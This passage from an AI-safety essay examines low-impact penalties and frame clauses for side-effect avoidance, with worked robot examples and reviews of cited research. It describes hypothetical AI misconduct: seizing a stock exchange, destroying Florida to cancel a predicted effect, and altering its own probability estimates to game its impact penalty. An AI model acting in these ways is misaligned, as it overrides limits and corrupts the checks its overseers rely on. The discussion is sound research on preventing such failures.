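In the readable vocabulary, the designer exempts the row and the column, keeps v, and the robot takes the detour. But suppose the designer numbers the 19 states in an arbitrary order and uses the five binary digits of that number as the variables. The detour passes through seven states, and in about three quarters of all numberings every digit changes somewhere along it. The designer then has to exempt all five digits, which leaves no clause at all. The two vocabularies are equally complete, but only the readable one allows an exemption for movement that doesn't also cover the vase. This is a good argument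 for choosing the right variables, even when the vocabulary is already complete.

Exempting does have one real advantage over naming. If the designer forgets a proposition, the vase breaks and perhaps nobody notices for a week. If the designer forgets an exemption, the robot stands still, and everyone notices at the first trial. The trouble is what happens next, because the designer will add exemptions until the robot moves, and each of them can let a harm back in:

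- **Position.** The robot has to move, so its location is exempt. It may then finish its task and park across the fire exit.
- **Time.** The clock runs whatever the robot does, so "it is before six o'clock" has to be exempt too. Nothing now stops the robot from making its owner miss the last train.
- **Battery.** Any movement uses charge, and with the charge exempt the robot may run flat halfway up the stairs.
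- **Dust.** Wheels stir up dust. An exemption for where the dust lies also permits blowing it onto a wet painting.
- **Messages.** An AI that answers questions must be free to produce an answer. Armstrong and Levinstein consider leaving the content of the AI's message out of the penalty, and warn that this blocks other routes of influence without making the message itself safe.

Some of these exemptions can be narrower. Armstrong and Levinstein exempt the AI's own electricity use but suggest that the whole country's consumption could stay on the list, as long as the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. Similarly, a designer could exempt the battery's exact charge and keep "the charge is above 20%".

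They also describe a way to exempt one result from the penalty without exempting its side effects. Suppose an AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and a stock is chosen at random if the AI never switches on. If the recommended stock beats all the others, the AI's owners announce that the advice was good. The penalty then compares two worlds where they make this announcement, one where the AI chose the stock and one where the random choice was right, which has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The AI isn't penalized for the success itself, but it would be penalized for taking over the stock exchange to achieve it, because its world would then look very different from one with a lucky guess.

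This is the most promising answer to the exemption problem, but it requires a task that can sometimes be accomplished by chance without causing harm. If a robot moving at random usually breaks the vase before it reaches the goal, the comparison permits a broken vase. For a task such as curing cancer, there may be no useful example of success by chance to compare with.

### When every act changes everything

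A soft clause penalizes changes without forbidding them, so the agent can still make the ones it needs, and the clause seems not to need exemptions. But Eliezer Yudkowsky objects, in Arbital's article on low impact, that every act affects everything at a fine enough grain, if only through a minute gravitational pull. A penalty that counts every variable an act influences is then the same for all acts, so it can't affect which one the agent chooses.

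The change count is less extreme, since it counts an influence on a proposition only when its truth value flips, but it runs into trouble too. Suppose the vocabulary gains 2,000 propositions about where grains of dust lie, and the baseline is what would have happened if the robot had stood still. Any movement stirs the air and reshuffles the dust, so each grain's proposition has an even chance of differing from the baseline. Either route then causes about 1,000 changes on average, and breaking the vase adds one more.

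| The robot | Reward | Changes, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the detour | 0.5314 | 1,000 |
| Takes the direct path | 0.6561 | 1,001 |

The two routes still differ by one change, so λ must still exceed 0.1247 to make the detour better than the direct path. But the detour is better than standing still only if λ is below about 0.0005. No λ satisfies both conditions, so the robot either breaks the vase or does nothing.

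Two further problems arise if the robot's route doesn't have to score better than standing still. If a longer route stirs up more dust, say 250 grains per move, the detour causes 1,500 changes and the direct path 1,001, so the penalty favors breaking the vase. And a robot that learns from experience has to detect a difference of 1 between counts that each have a standard deviation of about 22. It needs about 4,000 runs of each route for that difference to be twice its standard error.

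The usual reply is to count only foreseeable changes. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice, who wins. The effect is large, but they don't want to count it as high impact, because many small things could have swung the election and nobody could have predicted that breakfast would.

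The reply works very well for the dust. The robot works out the probability of each proposition if it acts and if it stands still, then adds up the differences between these probabilities, instead of comparing two worlds grain by grain. Each grain has the same probability of lying in a given place either way, so it contributes 0, while the broken vase contributes 1. Any λ above 0.1247 now protects the vase. *The mathematics of reduced impact* also requires calculating the probabilities before taking the differences. If the robot instead estimated how different the two worlds would be, it would count the 1,000 grains again, because it knows that they will land differently even though it doesn't know how.

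Arbital's worry that this permits poisoning people as long as nobody knows who will be hurt applies only to some versions. Suppose the poison kills one of 1,000 residents at random. Each resident's chance of being alive falls by 0.001, and the sum over all residents is 1, the same as for killing a particular person. A penalty based on the largest single difference would be only 0.001, and one that counted only changes more likely than not would be 0. But the sum misses changes in how outcomes are correlated. Suppose 1,000 houses each have an independent 1% chance of burning down, and the agent rewires them so that there is a 1% chance that all burn together and otherwise none do. Each house's risk is unchanged, so the sum is 0. A measure that compares whole combinations of truth values, like Armstrong and Levinstein's cells, would register the change.

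The more serious difficulty is again an agent that predicts much better than people do. A robot able to calculate where every grain will land would again count about 1,000 changes, leaving no workable value for λ. Arbital's article describes how this could happen to an AI that grows more capable. In training, its model of the world has few causal links, so most of the world seems unaffected by its actions, and the penalty makes it careful. Later it in effect refines its own vocabulary by adopting a model in which each of its acts affects everything, and the penalty stops protecting against side effects because it no longer distinguishes between acts.

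An agent that can foresee a change may also want to cancel it. In the discussion below *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a critic imagines a question-answering AI whose "yes" makes the reader sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realizes this and destroys Florida in the way most like a hurricane. A defender of the proposal replies that the AI wouldn't normally be able to predict this, which is true of present weather forecasts but doesn't help with an AI that can. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that an AI might also alter the part of itself that estimates probabilities, because it uses those estimates to calculate the penalty. They argue that an AI committed to low impact would want its later versions to keep the commitment, but don't find this fully reassuring.

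Arbital's article also suggests a more modest use for an impact measure, sorting the changes a plan would cause by size and showing the large ones to the operators. A change count can't do this, because it gives every changed proposition the same size. The vase would be one line among 1,001, and the owner would have to find it. Merging the dust into a few coarse variables first would put the vase near the top, but whoever merged it would have to know that grains of dust matter less than vases.

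### Every object and every property

Propositional vocabularies need a separate statement for every vase. First-order logic, which can speak of "every x", needs only one:

□ ∀x (Whole(x) ↔ ○Whole(x)).

This clause requires every whole object to stay whole and every broken one to stay broken, except at the last step of the run. It improves on a finite list of objects because it covers even a vase that somebody buys years after the designer wrote it. But it protects objects only from changes in the predicates it names. For example, it permits a red wine stain on the carpet, because the carpet stays whole.

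The temporal logic that Olivieri and colleagues use for rewards has such quantifiers, but they work only within one time step. A formula can require every object to be whole at a single moment, but "next" has to stay outside the quantifier. The full logic makes up for this with an operator for a variable's next value. If one variable holds a table of every object's condition, a formula can require each entry to stay the same. But satisfiability in the full logic is undecidable in general. Even when the underlying theory is decidable, the known procedure may never halt on an unsatisfiable formula.

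Olivieri and colleagues therefore remove the operator. They argue that comparing values across time is neither natural nor useful in specifying rewards, because this layer of the formula should only collect information available at the current moment. That is reasonable for their tasks, such as parking a car, but a stepwise frame clause needs to compare values across time.

A designer could try two substitutes for the stepwise clause. The first is to record every object's starting condition as a constant and compare its later condition with that. This works as well as the stepwise clause for objects present at the start, but a vase that arrives during the run has no starting value. The second is to require that "at every moment, every vase is whole". This covers vases that arrive later, but if a broken vase is already in the bin, the requirement is false from the start and no behavior can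 satisfy it.

Removing the operator also gives the formulas a finite vocabulary again. Olivieri and colleagues replace each first-order part with a single letter, and a solver works out which letters are true at every step. A formula that tells a car to visit two points in order without leaving a permitted strip uses three letters. They say the solver acts as "an extremely general labeling function", and the proof about runs with the same label trace applies to its output. Merging can also remove part of a penalty, as with the shelf of three vases. If "every vase is whole" is one letter, a soft clause penalizes only the first vase that breaks.

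Quantifying over properties as well, so that every object must keep every property it has, removes the need for a list of predicates but forbids any change to the world. Let s be the current state of the world. Every object now has the property of being in a world in state s, and it must still have that property at the next step, so the world must still be in state s. Fodor's fridgeons have a property of this kind, since a particle can gain or lose it without itself changing. To exclude such properties, the designer would have to say which ones are genuine, which would reopen the choice of variables.

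### Objects and beliefs outside the model

All of this assumes that the set of states is known. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* defines side effects as changes in the real world, because a learned planning model may fail to predict some of them. So even a vocabulary that distinguishes every state in the model can miss differences in the real world.

New objects are the simplest example. The five propositions that completely describe the vase grid have 32 combinations of truth values. If a cat moves in and can be asleep or awake in each of the 19 old states, there are now 38 states, so some must share a label however the designer assigns them.

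*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a designer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass to reach a target, and who forgets that lava might exist. The designer could write this reward by training a classifier to sort terrain into the three known types. When the robot meets lava, the classifier arbitrarily labels it dirt, grass or target, so maximizing the reward is likely to lead the robot into the lava. *Inverse Reward Design* also includes easier tests in which the robot has an indicator for the unplanned terrain, but concedes that these are unrealistic. A frame clause has the same difficulty, because labels for dirt and grass can't protect something the designer never imagined.

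A designer could add a catch-all proposition, "there is something unfamiliar here", and have the robot stop or ask when it becomes true. That would probably help with lava, but it wouldn't help with a familiar object in an unfamiliar role, such as an ordinary jar that holds somebody's ashes.

Other harms involve what people know or believe. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, in *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (2022), define an epistemic side effect as an unintended change to an agent's knowledge or beliefs. A robot can cause a false belief by throwing out a cake that its owner still expects to eat, or cause ignorance by putting things where nobody will find them. True beliefs can also do harm. In one of their examples, a virtual assistant correctly tells Bob, who doesn't know there is a pandemic, that the mall is open.

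They tested a remedy in a small simulated kitchen, where a robot cooks a meal and leaves before a person comes in. The person didn't watch the robot and can't see inside closed cupboards. One version of the robot gets only its task reward. The second also gets a reward for how well the person can be expected to do afterwards, but assumes the person sees everything. The third takes into account what the person has actually observed. The table shows how much reward the person loses because of the robot.

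| What happens | Task reward only | Assumes the person sees everything | Considers what the person has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: The person needs the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B: The person needs the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: As in A, but the person checks only one cupboard | Unlimited | 0 | 0 |
| D: The floor is wet and the robot's shortest path knocks over the warning sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| E: An open cupboard would reveal food that has expired | 8 | 8 | 0 |

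In the first three experiments, the dishes and utensils start in different cupboards. The robot with only its task reward puts everything in the corner cupboard, which is quickest. The second robot puts everything in the cupboard that is nearer for someone who knows where things are. The third puts each item back where the person expects it, at a cost of 4 to itself. The experiments are demonstrations more than tests, because Klassen and colleagues wrote the person's possible policies by hand.

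An ordinary frame clause that compared the last state with the first would have worked here if the vocabulary covered the items, the sign and the cupboard doors. The robot would have had to put the items back, leave the sign standing and shut any door that was closed when it arrived. People's beliefs about a room stay true if the room stays the same, so a rich physical vocabulary protects many beliefs without naming any.

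A richer vocabulary doesn't close the gap when the task itself changes something that people have beliefs about. A robot told to rearrange the cupboards must be allowed to move the dishes, so it isn't penalized for leaving without telling anyone that it moved them. A richer vocabulary also fails when the robot changes only what someone believes. A robot that carelessly mentions a surprise party may not have moved any objects. A complete vocabulary would have to include what each person believes, which is mostly unobservable. Klassen and colleagues don't represent beliefs explicitly either, and they have no direct way to penalize a false one. Their robot avoids creating a false belief only if the belief would lower the person's expected reward.

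### Harm to variables left off the list

The finite argument shows that a complete vocabulary closes the gap, but new objects and beliefs mean that the vocabulary will probably never be complete. The practical question is how the damage changes as the vocabulary grows. Researchers could test this by keeping some variables out of every vocabulary, training agents with longer and longer frame clauses, and measuring the damage to the held-out variables. No published study appears to have done this. Standard planning benchmarks can't reveal the damage because, as *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* points out, they assume that the state description and the goal are both complete.

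*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) comes close to testing whether a richer vocabulary closes the gap. It trains agents on nine flawed rewards in four environments and then scores them on the true reward. Some of the flawed rewards measure the right thing over too small a part of the world, which is similar to a vocabulary that leaves things out. But the study varies the agents' capacity, not the number of things the reward covers.

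In simple models, adding labels can either increase or eliminate damage to objects that never get one. Suppose a room has 20 fragile objects, 5 of which are held out and never labeled. Every route to the goal breaks exactly one object, and any unlabeled object is equally likely to be the one on the shortest permitted route. With no labels, the agent breaks a held-out object in 25% of runs. This rises to 33% with 5 labels, 50% with 10, and 100% with 15, because the held-out objects are then the only ones the agent is permitted to break. Suppose instead that there is a harmless route, that the floor starts out clear, and that anything that breaks leaves shards. A single label for "the floor is clear", with a stepwise clause to keep it true, then reduces damage to the held-out objects to zero.

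Real rooms have some of both features, and the order in which the designer adds labels may matter as much as their number. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show this for a robot that never wastes resources, so whatever it takes from one attribute goes to another. If its objective covers the attributes that give people the most utility per unit of resource, small improvements in the objective also make people better off, even though other attributes lose resources. A study of held-out variables could therefore compare adding labels in random order with adding them in an order of priority chosen by people or a language model. If damage to the held-out objects fell steadily in both cases, that would be strong evidence for simply adding propositions. If it fell only with the chosen order, the benefit would come from knowing what people care about. If it rose in both, a longer list would have to be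 combined with measures that don't depend on a list.
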